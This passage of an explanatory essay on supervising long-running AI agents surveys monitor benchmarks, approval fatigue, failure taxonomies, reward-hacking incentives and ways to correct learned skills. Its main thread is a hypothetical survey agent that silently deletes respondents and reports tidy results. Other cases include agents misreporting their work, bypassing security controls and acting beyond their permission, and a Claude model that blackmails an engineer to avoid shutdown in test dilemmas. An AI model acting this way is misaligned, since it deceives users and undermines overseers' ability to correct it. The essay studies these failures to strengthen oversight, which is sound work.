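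*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) makes this case with an agent that drops incomplete records, an example very close to the survey. Dropping them may be reasonable, but the user would want to know about it.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, doubt that the person who receives the monitor's list will be in a good state to judge it. They argue that supervising agents wears down the attention and skill that supervision requires, and that current agent designs make this worse.

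### Approval fatigue

Many agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how these requests usually lead to "approval fatigue" among users of the company's coding agent, who click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, describes a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the testing company replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. Claude Code's auto mode, in which software decides whether to block an action, would have stopped 89% of these commands. The testers may have had little to lose, and Anthropic published the result as it made auto mode the default on most plans. But even if people protecting their own files refused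 three times as often, they would still approve most of the dangerous commands.

The 89% applies to obviously dangerous commands. The deletion at call 180 looks routine, so this test gives little idea of whether auto mode would stop it.

Mitchell and colleagues explain such lapses partly by the fact that the user who wants the survey analysis finished also has to check it, and each approval interrupts their own work. To judge an action properly, the user has to remember the agent's plan, know what it has already done and foresee what the action will cause. Mitchell and colleagues also rely on a 1983 paper in which Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation. The more an automated system does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared for the rare cases in which the system fails. A user whose agents have cleaned every survey for two years may no longer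 remember why people who skip the income question matter.

Tired reviewers can also harm training. If a developer counts every approval as evidence of good work, an agent with inattentive reviewers earns approval for confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Training then produces more of both, and the reviewers look even less closely. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as reward hacking in which the agent exploits the human rater.

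The evidence for lapses of attention is stronger than the evidence for lasting damage to people's skills. The paper cites long-standing research on automation as evidence of lasting damage, but much of its evidence about AI comes from users' own accounts and studies of chatbots. One early study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but this does not show that supervisors of agents lose their judgement. Critics also expect people to adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for people to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan that is already running.

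Several of their remedies would suit the survey. The user could write down how to treat missing incomes before seeing what the agent did, which would make them less likely to drift into agreeing with it. An employer could plant known errors in agents' work and give reviewers a break or more training when they miss them. Reviewers could regularly clean a survey by hand. An agent could also finish a logical unit of work and then show all of its changes together, so that the user judges related actions at once. The user would then be reviewing high-level actions, provided that they see the changes and not only the action's name.

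Mitchell and colleagues include better tools in their programme but don't think tools are enough. An explanation can be wrong, or can make people trust a bad result, and no interface removes the fatigue of a long session. Monitors could still be useful under this argument, but they would have to meet a higher standard: finding the decisions that matter without flagging so many others that reviewers stop looking.

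### Three tests for monitors

Sun and colleagues built AgentMonBench to measure how well monitors find the decisions that matter in a long run. It contains three tests of 100 cases each, all from software engineering.

SpecGAP tests whether a monitor can find requirements missing from a specification. The researchers took software projects with detailed written specifications and deleted four or five important conditions from most of the documents, 484 in total, without changing the code. A deleted condition might be the rule for scoring unanswered questions in an evaluation, which can reverse the ranking of the models being compared. The monitor reads the shortened document and the code, and has to list the important behavior that the document no longer covers. The survey user leaves a similar gap by asking for an analysis without mentioning people who skip questions. To prepare the answers,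 the researchers used two independent procedures to trace each deleted condition to the code. Human reviewers then chose between the results or corrected them.

SilentSwap leaves the document complete and changes the code. Each project contains five small substitutions, such as accepting an answer with a similar meaning where the document demands an exact match. The project's existing tests still pass. For each substitution, the researchers added a test that passes on the original code and fails on the altered code, confirming that the behavior changed. They also ran each added test with the other four substitutions present to check that it responded only to its own. The monitor doesn't see these added tests and has to find all five changes and describe the behavior before and after each one.

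FeedbackTrace uses real sessions in which programmers worked with coding agents and later objected to something the agent had done. In one session, the agent's cleanup routine risked deleting saved data that the user needed to keep. FeedbackTrace cuts each record just before the objection. The monitor then has to identify the one decision that the agent should have asked the user to confirm, and cite one or two pieces of evidence for it. FeedbackTrace includes only sessions in which a search found no other decision that would qualify.

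In each test, two human reviewers working independently agreed on about 93% of the answers. FeedbackTrace comes closest to the survey user's situation, but its answers depend on users having noticed a problem. The survey user is pleased with the report and never objects, so the test couldn't include a session like that.

### An index that leads back to the calls

A monitor can read the record in its original order or in an organised version. Sun and colleagues wrote a program that turns a trajectory into what they call an Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph.

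1. It cuts the record into pieces of evidence. Each piece is either one paragraph of the agent's text or one tool call together with its result, and each gets a permanent label.
2. It groups the pieces into behaviors. A behavior consists of what the user asked for, what the agent did about it and what the agent reported back.
3. It collects behaviors that belong to the same task, and links tasks when one refers to another or comes directly after it.
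4. It shows the monitor the behaviors task by task, with their original positions in the record, and marks the task that was under way at the end.

In the survey example, one behavior might contain the request for an analysis, the deletion at call 180 and its result, and the agent's statement that all columns are complete. A monitor that sees these together is more likely to notice that the statement leaves out 3,000 people. For code, the program instead groups conditions, operations and results, and links functions that call or pass data to each other.

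The graph is an abstraction too, since it replaces a chronological record with groups that its designers chose. But unlike a list of 40 action names, which discards the calls, the graph keeps each call's original text and location. A program builds the graph using fixed rules, without training or a language model, so the same trajectory always produces the same groups. These rules stay the same even if retraining the agent changes what "clean the data" refers to.

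### What eight models found

The scoring differs between the tests. On SpecGAP, it combines precision *P*, the share of a monitor's findings that are correct, with recall *R*, the share of the missing requirements that it finds:

score = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

If a project has five missing requirements and a monitor reports ten findings, three of them correct, its precision is 0.3, its recall is 0.6 and its score is 0.4. On SilentSwap, a monitor scores 1 for describing all five changes correctly, 0.5 for four and 0 for three or fewer. On FeedbackTrace, it scores 1 for naming the right decision and 0.5 for an incomplete match. Two language models graded the answers, and the table shows the average of their grades. Each cell gives the score with the original material first, then the score with the graph.

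| Monitor | Omitted requirements | Changed behavior | Decision the user objected to |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.250 → 0.326 | 0.268 → 0.288 | 0.460 → 0.485 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.275 → 0.392 | 0.583 → 0.603 | 0.513 → 0.508 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.456 → 0.505 | 0.598 → 0.598 | 0.480 → 0.493 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.328 → 0.331 | 0.223 → 0.268 | 0.378 → 0.480 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.376 → 0.372 | 0.125 → 0.155 | 0.415 → 0.480 |
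| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.123 → 0.218 | 0.135 → 0.160 | 0.258 → 0.280 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.494 → 0.558 | 0.690 → 0.730 | 0.420 → 0.505 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.481 → 0.526 | 0.678 → 0.710 | 0.443 → 0.518 |

The graph usually helped, but the best score for finding the decision a user later objected to was only 0.518, from GLM-5.3. Incomplete matches earn half a point, so this doesn't mean it fully identified 52 decisions out of 100. It cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 57 cases. The graders also disagreed about how well it did. GLM-5.2, an earlier model from the same family, gave it 0.570, while Qwen3.7-Max gave it 0.465 and scored GPT-5.6 Terra without the graph slightly higher.

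Today's best monitors can probably do better. The researchers ran every model with reasoning off or set to low, and stronger models exist. The monitor also had to pick a single decision, although a user could easily check a list of five. But the test was easier than real work in one way, because the researchers told the monitor that every session contained a decision worth raising.

Better searching would not have prevented most of the errors. Sun and colleagues examined the failures of three models that used the graph. In every FeedbackTrace failure, the monitor's input already contained all the relevant evidence, but the monitor still chose the wrong decision or described the right one incompletely. The same was true of roughly 70% to 80% of the failures they examined on the two tests with code. A monitor could likewise detect that call 180 removes incomplete rows but leave it out as too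 routine. To identify the call as important, it would have to take into account that this user wants to describe the whole population.

Length made the task harder. In the shortest third of the FeedbackTrace sessions, the same three models cited a correct piece of evidence 67% of the time when they read the original record. In the longest third, they did so 42% of the time with the original record and 53% with the graph. The longest session had about 327,000 tokens, while the survey agent would produce a million in one night if each of its 2,000 calls took 500 tokens, including the result.

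### False alarms

In a separate experiment, Sun and colleagues mixed 50 sessions that contained a decision worth raising with 50 that didn't, and asked three of the models to tell them apart. The first two columns of figures below show their results with the graph. The other two apply those rates to an invented workload of 100 runs, five of which need the user's attention.

| Monitor | Flagged when it should | Flagged when it shouldn't | Runs flagged out of 100 | Share of flags that are correct |
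|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94% | 84% | about 85 | 6% |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 30% | about 31 | 9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 16% | about 18 | 15% |

GPT-5.6 Luna catches nearly every important decision by flagging nearly every run, so the user would still have to open about 85 of them. GLM-5.3 flags only 18 runs but misses almost half of those that matter. A user who finds a real problem in only two or three of the 18 may start to dismiss the flags, as people do with permission requests. The exact rates are uncertain because each group had only 50 sessions, but a monitor would need a far lower false alarm rate before most of its flags were worth opening.

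An agent can also review its own work before a person sees it. Sun and colleagues connected the graph to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and gave it five research tasks based on publicly reported problems. In one task, a classifier's accuracy rose from 71.7% to 75% after the agent added 80 training examples. Without the review tools, Codex reported an improvement. With them, it discovered that eight of the added examples came from the classifier's test data, told the user, and kept the original version. Codex disclosed the main problem in all five tasks with the tools and in none without them. Each task was run only once with the tools and once without, and the tasks were chosen because they contained a known problem, so the results don't show how often such a review would find an unexpected problem.

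### Making the run easier for a person to read

Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) leave more of the judgement to people in *Atlas*. They first interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers who use agents, all of whom had trouble working out what an agent had decided and why. One discovered by accident that the agent had limited a sample to 20 instead of 2,000. Another lost an entire experiment to one incorrect condition in the code, and noticed only because the result looked suspicious to an expert.

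Their tool, Atlas, displays a finished run as a tree with the research goal at its root. Each node is one turn of the agent's work, and the branches show the directions it pursued, put off or rejected, with its reasons. A user can open a node to see the papers, experiments and findings it produced, or start from a finding and trace it back to the decision behind it. Atlas can also arrange the same outputs in six ways, including as a table, timeline or graph.

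Fourteen researchers each reviewed two runs on topics of their own, one in Atlas and one in an ordinary chat window with a file viewer. The runs lasted 84 minutes on average, and participants had about 20 minutes to review each one. The median rating for understanding the agent's decisions was 6.0 with Atlas and 3.8 with the ordinary interface. Thirteen of the 14 reported a lower workload with Atlas. The ordinary interface contained the same record, including the directions the agent had rejected, but participants often failed to find them in the long text.

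So the way software presents a run can matter even when it adds no information. But Suh and colleagues measured how well people felt they understood the run, not how many errors they found. A clear display could make reviewers more confident without making them more accurate, as AI explanations sometimes do. One participant in a later week-long trial did correct a real mistake. The agent's chat summary implied that an experiment had worked, but the tree showed that the agent had never obtained the intended data.

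A tree of decisions also depends on which choices the agent treated as decisions. If the survey agent never considered estimating the missing incomes, call 180 might not appear as a fork, and the user would see a single branch called "clean the data".

### Failures that people notice

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities and used a language model to find posts in which users described an agent carrying out a task in a way they hadn't wanted. The researchers found 6,623 such failures in 4,367 posts and sorted them into 23 kinds. The most common, at 15.4%, was an agent that kept running without making progress. Ignoring an explicit instruction made up 13.0%, departing from the expected course or an agreed plan 11.5%, and misreporting what the agent had done 10.3%.

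The last two are the most serious for someone who reads only high-level actions, because the action names can match the approved plan even when the agent didn't follow it.

Mittal's team then surveyed 73 experienced users. When asked to recall a time when an agent had let them down, only 36 described a specific failure of this kind. Each person then read five scenarios and rated how serious the failure was and how easy it would be to notice. Across the 23 kinds of failure, people tended to rate the more serious ones as harder to notice (the rank correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders). For example, people rated bypassing a security control as one of the two most serious failures, and only five of the 17 who rated it had experienced it. By contrast, 13 of 16 had experienced excessive flattery, which is visible in the agent's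 replies.

These ratings are only the participants' opinions about what they would notice, and no one tested whether they would have caught each failure. People also can't report failures they missed, so the figure of five in 17 may be too low. The same bias affects the Reddit posts and the objections behind FeedbackTrace, so all three sources probably contain too few failures that, like the deletion, leave the user satisfied.

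In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its own agents had treated routine instructions as permission to do more than anyone intended. Acting outside the task accounts for 7.5% of the failures in the Reddit study. A monitor that compares each action only with the agent's plan may miss this, because the plan can already include the permission the agent wrongly assumed. The monitor has to compare the actions with the user's request, which in the survey example is a single sentence.

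Mittal and colleagues recommend that software organise an agent's actions under goals and subgoals and attach independent evidence, such as screenshots, so that users don't have to rely on the agent's own report. Some users already look beyond that report. After an agent changed more than it should have, one participant made a habit of reading the file changes instead of the agent's summary.

### How many agents one person can oversee

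Careful review takes time, which limits how many agents one person can be responsible for. Researchers in human-robot interaction describe that limit with two quantities. Neglect time, *N*, is how long a robot keeps working acceptably when nobody attends to it. Interaction time, *I*, is how long a person then needs to get it going properly again. Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can run:

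fan-out = *N*/*I* + 1

If an agent can work alone for 60 minutes and then needs 15 minutes of attention, one person can run five agents, since 60/15 + 1 = 5. While one agent gets its 15 minutes, the other four are working. This fills all of the person's time, so if two agents need help at once, one has to wait.

High-level actions may lengthen both the time an agent works without help and the time each review takes. An agent that can handle whole subtasks needs help less often, but each review covers more work, and the reviewer may also have to find out what a learned action did. The figures below are invented.

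| Effect of high-level actions | Neglect time | Interaction time | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 minutes | 15 minutes | 5 |
| Longer runs, no extra review | 120 minutes | 15 minutes | 9 |
| Longer runs, twice as much review | 120 minutes | 30 minutes | 5 |
| Longer runs, four times as much review | 120 minutes | 60 minutes | 3 |

The researchers Suh and colleagues interviewed gave rough figures for how long their runs lasted and how long they took to review. One researcher's runs lasted two to eight hours, and making sense of the results took at least two hours. That gives a fan-out of at most five for the longest runs and two for the shortest. Another's runs lasted five to 30 minutes and took 30 minutes to an hour to review, so that person could keep at most two agents busy.

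The formula also applies only if someone can tell when the work stops being acceptable. The survey user leaves the agent alone for eight hours and spends 15 minutes on the report, which suggests a fan-out of 33. But the agent spoiled the analysis at call 180, 43 minutes into the night. If the user reads all 2,000 calls at ten seconds each, this takes more than five and a half hours and the fan-out falls to about 2.4. A monitor that reliably picked the right ten calls would raise the fan-out to about 20, with a minute for each call and 15 for the report. A monitor that misses half of the important decisions allows the same fan-out, but the user then approves many of the runs that contain those decisions.

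### How people supervise agents now

The most detailed figures on real use come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers late 2025 and early 2026. Among people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with every action approved automatically. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

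Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action in advance to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but a count of interruptions doesn't show whether people interrupted at the right moments. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users who interrupt are also watching the work, unlike the survey user, who is asleep at call 180.

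The agent can bring a decision to the user's attention. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and 35% of its stops were to offer a choice between approaches. This is the most direct way for a user to learn of a choice like deleting or estimating, but it works only when the agent recognises that there is a choice. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

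People tend to be less involved in an agent's work when the task is harder. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, a person was involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. These are a language model's estimates from individual calls, and they don't account for any later review. The model also classified only 0.8% of actions as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Reversible actions can still do harm if nobody knows to reverse them, so the low figure is reassuring only about immediate damage.

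Anthropic's own staff also intervened less in Claude Code sessions, from an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December. The agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period, so they may have intervened less because it needed less help. However, Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* reports that engineers in an August 2025 company study said they could fully delegate no more than 20% of their work, mostly the tedious parts. The study included a survey of 132 engineers and 53 interviews.

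Runs as long as the survey agent's were very rare in this data. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and the 99.9th percentile had only just passed 45 minutes by January 2026. These figures predate August 2026, when Anthropic made auto mode the default on most plans, so people probably approve a smaller share of actions now.

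## Whether a faulty learned action can be corrected

Suppose a reviewer finds in the record of the survey run that "clean the data" removed 3,000 people. Repairing this analysis won't protect the next survey, so the reviewer also has to change the action.

### Three places to make the repair

The deletion could have come from a fault in the high-level policy that chose the action, in the sub-policy that carried it out, or in the rule that ended it.

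| Place | What went wrong in the survey run | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| High-level policy | The agent chose a cleaning action suited to sales records, where incomplete rows are abandoned orders | Teach the agent when to choose a different action |
| Sub-policy | The agent chose a suitable action, but its way of cleaning deletes people who skip a question | Change how the action treats missing answers |
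| Termination rule | Cleaning can't end while any column has a blank, so no later action gets the chance to estimate the incomes | Let cleaning end with the blanks marked |

The finished report looks the same in all three cases, so a user's complaint that too many households seem to be coping doesn't show which part to change. A repair in the wrong place may leave the fault intact. If training makes the agent less likely to choose "clean the data", the next survey keeps its duplicates, and the agent still deletes people whenever it does choose the action. If a developer teaches the sub-policy to estimate incomes but cleaning still can't end while a blank remains, the agent may delete the few people whose incomes it has no basis for estimating.

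If the reviewer has a copy of the file from before the cleaning, they can replay that part of the night and change one thing at a time. Each replay takes about 12 minutes because it can stop once the cleaning ends, when the reviewer can count the people left in the file. If more than one change keeps the 3,000 people in the file, the reviewer can pick the one that least affects other work.

This works best when the three parts are separate. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999), which introduced options, treats an option as a policy that designers can examine and change. In many language-model agents, however, one network chooses the action, carries it out and decides when it is finished, so training aimed at one of these also changes the weights behind the other two.

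### Interrupting an action

Sutton and colleagues proved that an agent can safely end an option early under one condition. While option ω runs, the agent can compare *Q*(*s*, ω), the return it expects from continuing until the option ends, with *V*(*s*), the return it expects from stopping now and letting the high-level policy choose again. If the agent stops only when

*Q*(*s*, ω) < *V*(*s*)

its expected return doesn't fall from any starting state, and it rises from every state that might lead to such an interruption. Up to the moment of interruption, the old and new behavior are identical. After it, the agent continues with something worth *V* in place of something worth less. The same argument then applies to each later option.

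In one example, an agent crosses an open area using seven controllers, each of which heads straight for its own landmark. Going all the way to each landmark takes 600 steps. An agent that switches as soon as another controller looks better cuts the corners and takes 474 steps, close to the 425 of the best possible route.

The theorem doesn't cover a person who interrupts for their own reasons. *Q* and *V* are expectations of the agent's reward. Suppose users' approval has taught the survey agent to expect 0.9 from finishing the deletion and 0.7 from starting again with estimates. By these values it should continue, and a user who stops it lowers its expected reward by 0.2. If training counts that loss, it favors behavior that makes interruption less likely, such as deleting people from the data while the user is asleep or describing the deletion as routine tidying. Developers can avoid this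 by leaving interrupted runs out of training, but then the agent learns nothing from the user's objection. Under the theorem, the agent could even abandon a slow, careful estimate of incomes and delete the people instead, because the theorem only guarantees that the agent's expected return doesn't fall, and that return favors tidy reports.

Interrupting an action can also cause damage. The agent in the landmark example can stop anywhere without harm, and it switches only when another controller is available. But suppose the survey agent deletes people from the file one region at a time, and the user stops it after eight of 20 regions. If every region has the same mix of households, the eight will show 60% coping and the other 12 will show 48%. The next comparison of regions will show a false 12-point gap, which would not have appeared if the agent had finished the deletion or never started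 it. Working on a copy and replacing the original only at the end prevents this, because the user can discard the copy. It doesn't help with actions that have already affected the outside world, such as emails to respondents.

Designers can instead build a stopping rule into the action. In Sutton and colleagues' options framework, the rule for ending an option can depend on everything since the option began, including how long it has run. Cleaning could end after 100 calls, or as soon as it has removed 1% of the sample. The high-level policy then learns the value of cleaning with that limit in place, so stopping doesn't cause an unexpected loss. The sub-policy may still learn to remove just under 1%.

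### Reuse spreads both the fault and the repair

Agents learn high-level actions so that they can reuse them. The action that spoiled the survey may also have been cleaning patient records, customer lists and sales figures for months. Correcting it once improves all later work in which incomplete records should be kept. But abandoned orders should be deleted, and if the correction makes the agent estimate every missing value instead, it will record sales that never happened.

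*SkillEvoReg* (2026) describes a failed repair to an agent's skill file. The file had 14 main sections, and a proposed update changed four of them. When the update made results worse on a validation test, an automatic repair step received the whole file. It was instructed to revise the file locally, but nothing enforced this, and it changed all 14 sections. Of 47 bullet points kept from the earlier version, only six had the same wording. The system saved the new file without testing it. Accuracy fell from 60.5% to 48.5%, because the agent failed 32 tasks it had previously solved and solved only eight it had previously failed. This is a single case, but testing the new file on the old tasks before saving it would have caught the drop.

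Repairing a learned action also makes the high-level policy's value estimates out of date. Suppose earlier failures left the agent with an estimate of 0.2 for "clean the data", compared with 0.5 for skipping it, and the repair raises the true value of cleaning to 0.8. If each use moves the estimate for cleaning a tenth of the way towards the true value, the estimate passes 0.5 after seven uses. But an agent that prefers the action with the highest estimate will rarely use the repaired one. If it tries cleaning in one run in 20, seven uses take about 140 runs. The agent corrects an estimate faster when it is too high, because it keeps choosing the action and seeing the results.

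Sutton and colleagues describe methods for learning about an option without waiting for it to finish. These methods can use any stretch of experience in which the agent acts as the option would have, even if the agent never chose that option. In a simulated set of rooms, they learned the outcomes of options significantly faster than methods that waited for each option to finish.

Language-model agents often have no explicit value estimate to update, but their skills can have outdated descriptions. In the format used by *SkillsBench* (2026), a benchmark of skill files, agents find a skill through its name and a one-line description. If someone rewrites the cleaning procedure but leaves the description as "removes incomplete rows", the agent will keep choosing that skill for the wrong files.

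### Hindsight feedback on the calls that mattered

When the sub-policy is at fault, training has to change what the agent does at call 180 without changing what it does at the other 1,999 calls. Yeo, Choi and colleagues developed a method for this in *HINT-SD* (May 2026). They argue that most actions in a failed run are either correct or consequences of an earlier mistake, so feedback on every action wastes effort and adds noise.

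After a failed run, the model reads the whole record and selects at most three steps that contributed to the failure. For each one, it writes what was wrong and what it should have done. The same model then acts as both teacher and student. The teacher sees the run up to that step plus the written feedback, while the student sees only the run. Training reduces

sum over selected steps of *D*( student's next-token probabilities ‖ teacher's next-token probabilities )

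where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the student would delete people with probability 0.8 and the teacher with probability 0.1, *D* is about 1.36, and it reaches zero when the student also deletes with probability 0.1. The student thus learns to act as if it had already received the feedback.

Yeo and colleagues tested a four-billion-parameter model on AppWorld and on BFCL v3, a benchmark of tasks that need several rounds of tool calls. The scores are success rates averaged over four attempts.

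| Training | BFCL v3 | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.94% | 5.98% |
| Reward for the final result only | 31.56% | 7.49% |
| Hindsight feedback applied to the whole failed run | 30.78% | 9.74% |
| Feedback at every turn | 28.28% | 7.65% |
| HINT-SD, first relevant step only | 36.25% | 16.54% |
| HINT-SD, up to three steps | 41.88% | 18.46% |

The largest gain over feedback at every turn was 13.60 percentage points, on BFCL v3. Each training step also took less time, 37.45 seconds compared with 84.76 seconds for feedback at every turn. But the best version still failed more than four in five AppWorld tasks.

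A separate experiment supports the idea that the placement of feedback matters. For each failed run, the researchers inserted one piece of feedback either at the start of a new attempt or just before the faulty step. On BFCL v3, success rose by 2.68 points with feedback at the start and by 8.67 points just before the faulty step.

Finding the right step is harder when the error causes no visible failure. Yeo and colleagues compared the selected steps with those chosen by a larger model, GPT-5.4-mini. The two matched exactly for 85.4% of errors in running a tool, but for only 57.4% of errors in reasoning or in keeping track of the situation. Allowing a difference of one turn raised the second figure to 85.1%. The deletion is a reasoning error, and a correction one call late would apply to a harmless file listing.

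The method also requires a signal that a run failed. A program can check for failure on both benchmarks, but the survey user is pleased, so HINT-SD would never be applied to the run. If a census exposed the error in June, a developer could mark the March run as a failure and ask the model where it went wrong. A model that treats dropping incomplete rows as normal might then wrongly identify the weighting as the mistake. Chen and colleagues find more generally that self-correction without outside evidence doesn't reliably improve reasoning. Better feedback helps, and the BFCL v3 score rose to 48.59% when GPT-5.4-mini wrote the feedback. A statistician's note on call 180 could serve the same purpose, though Yeo and colleagues didn't test feedback from people.

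### Editing a file or changing the weights

HINT-SD stores its correction in the model's weights, where nobody can read it. A reviewer can read a correction to a skill file and restore the old version if the change causes trouble. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory in language models, describes the same trade-off, in which information in weights is immediately available but harder to trace to its source or delete precisely.

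A correction is easier to undo when it is stored separately from the rest of what a model has learned. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) presents a system that keeps corrections to a model's factual answers in an external table. Deleting a row removes the correction completely, whereas reliably removing a fact that training has put into the weights is still an open research problem. Some changes to the model itself can also be reversed. In *Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA* (2026), each correction is a small addition to the model with its own key, and deleting the key restored the original answer and left the other corrections working. But the designers kept those corrections separate from the start, and a habit that an agent acquired over thousands of training runs has no such key.

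A skill file helps a reviewer correct a fault only if the fault is in the file. *Trajectory-Guided Fault Localization for Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) says that a repair system should distinguish lasting defects in a skill from incidental behavior by the agent. If the file says only "make sure every column is complete" and the agent deletes incomplete records, the deletion came from the model. The reviewer then has no bad line to remove, and has to add a rule and check that the agent follows it. Editing one file can also leave conflicting advice in another, such as an instruction in a weighting skill to drop incomplete records.

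Agents that write their own skills often write poor ones. In *SkillsBench*, agents wrote skill files for a task and then attempted it in a fresh session with only those files. The three agent set-ups tested this way scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills, while skills curated by people added 18.2 to 24.8 points. *SoK* (2026), a review of agent skills, notes that agents have done much better in settings such as games, where running the skill shows whether it works. It warns that libraries which grow without human oversight or strong checks may build up "skill debt", like software that nobody maintains.

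The survey agent's experience would do little to help it repair its own skill. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026) notes that a skill learned from experience can contain only what the agent's runs and scores reveal. One method for improving skills this way failed to beat the human-written skill it started from on five of seven benchmarks. More generally, the paper finds that recovery works mainly when a failure leaves a visible signal. If every user liked the tidy reports, the agent's past runs contain no evidence against the deletion.

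People don't necessarily maintain the files either. In *From Anatomy to Smells*, Hong (2026) checked real skill files against recommended writing practices and found that over 99% broke at least one. These breaches rarely disappeared in later versions. Not all of them are faults in behavior, but they suggest that many readable files get little careful review.

Some systems review skills as part of updating them. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) describes Memento-Skills, which identifies the skill that caused a failure, rewrites it, tests the new version before keeping it, and can restore the old one. *SkillOps* (2026) repairs small problems during a task and maintains the whole library afterwards. But a test that only checks for blanks would pass a skill that removes them by deleting people's records, so someone has to add a test that counts the people.

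A reviewer's ability to undo a faulty action also depends on the system's records. *Always-On Agents* (2026) explains that audits and rollbacks both fail when a system doesn't save where its stored information came from. If the log shows that the agent wrote the deletion rule in February, while working on sales records, the reviewer can restore the January file and find every survey that has used the rule since. Without that history, the reviewer can fix the next survey but won't know which earlier reports to withdraw. Access control also matters because skills are easy to edit. An agent that can write its own skills, or an intruder, may overwrite the reviewer's correction.

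### How far a correction carries over

Training on surveys might stop the agent from deleting the records of people who skip the income question, but not the records of patients who miss an appointment. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of problem at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. Older Claude models sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers attributed this mainly to a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chats without tool use. They compared ways of closing the gap in Claude Sonnet 4.

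| Training data | Amount of text, in tokens | Misbehavior in the test dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also explains its values | About 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

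Training on the advice data matched the best result with about one twenty-eighth of the text, although the AI in that data only talks to a user and never has to act. The resulting model also did best on a broader set of automated audits. Training on dilemmas similar to the test's didn't reduce misbehavior in those audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it hides the problem by improving the test score without making the model much safer elsewhere.

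They think the advice worked because it taught reasons as well as correct behavior. Misbehavior rose to 19% when they left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave). For the survey agent, the equivalent might be to have it advise researchers on how people missing from the data distort a result, then test it on patient records. Nobody has shown that the finding extends from blackmail to statistical habits.

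Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test, while Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of runs. For Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, this is weak evidence that the behavior was corrected in general, because Anthropic had trained both on similar dilemmas. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

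The improvements from training on principles lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmless behavior. But Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to hack rewards in training that encourages it. The survey agent's deletion is a form of reward hacking, so if pleased users keep rewarding it, the habit may return after the correction.

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is a broad judgement by a team at the same company rather than a new experiment, but it fits the failure of the similar dilemmas to improve the audits. It also makes the advice data's success look more like an exception than a result developers can count on. Lindsey's team now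 puts much of its effort into trying to find the root causes of unwanted behavior, including what a model was representing internally when it acted.

Corrections have carried over to new settings better when researchers could measure the fault well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods against ten well-measured faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. To use this approach on the deletion, an overseer would first need a benchmark that detects it. This could be a few hundred survey files for which someone has independently found out the incomes of the people who refused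 to state them.
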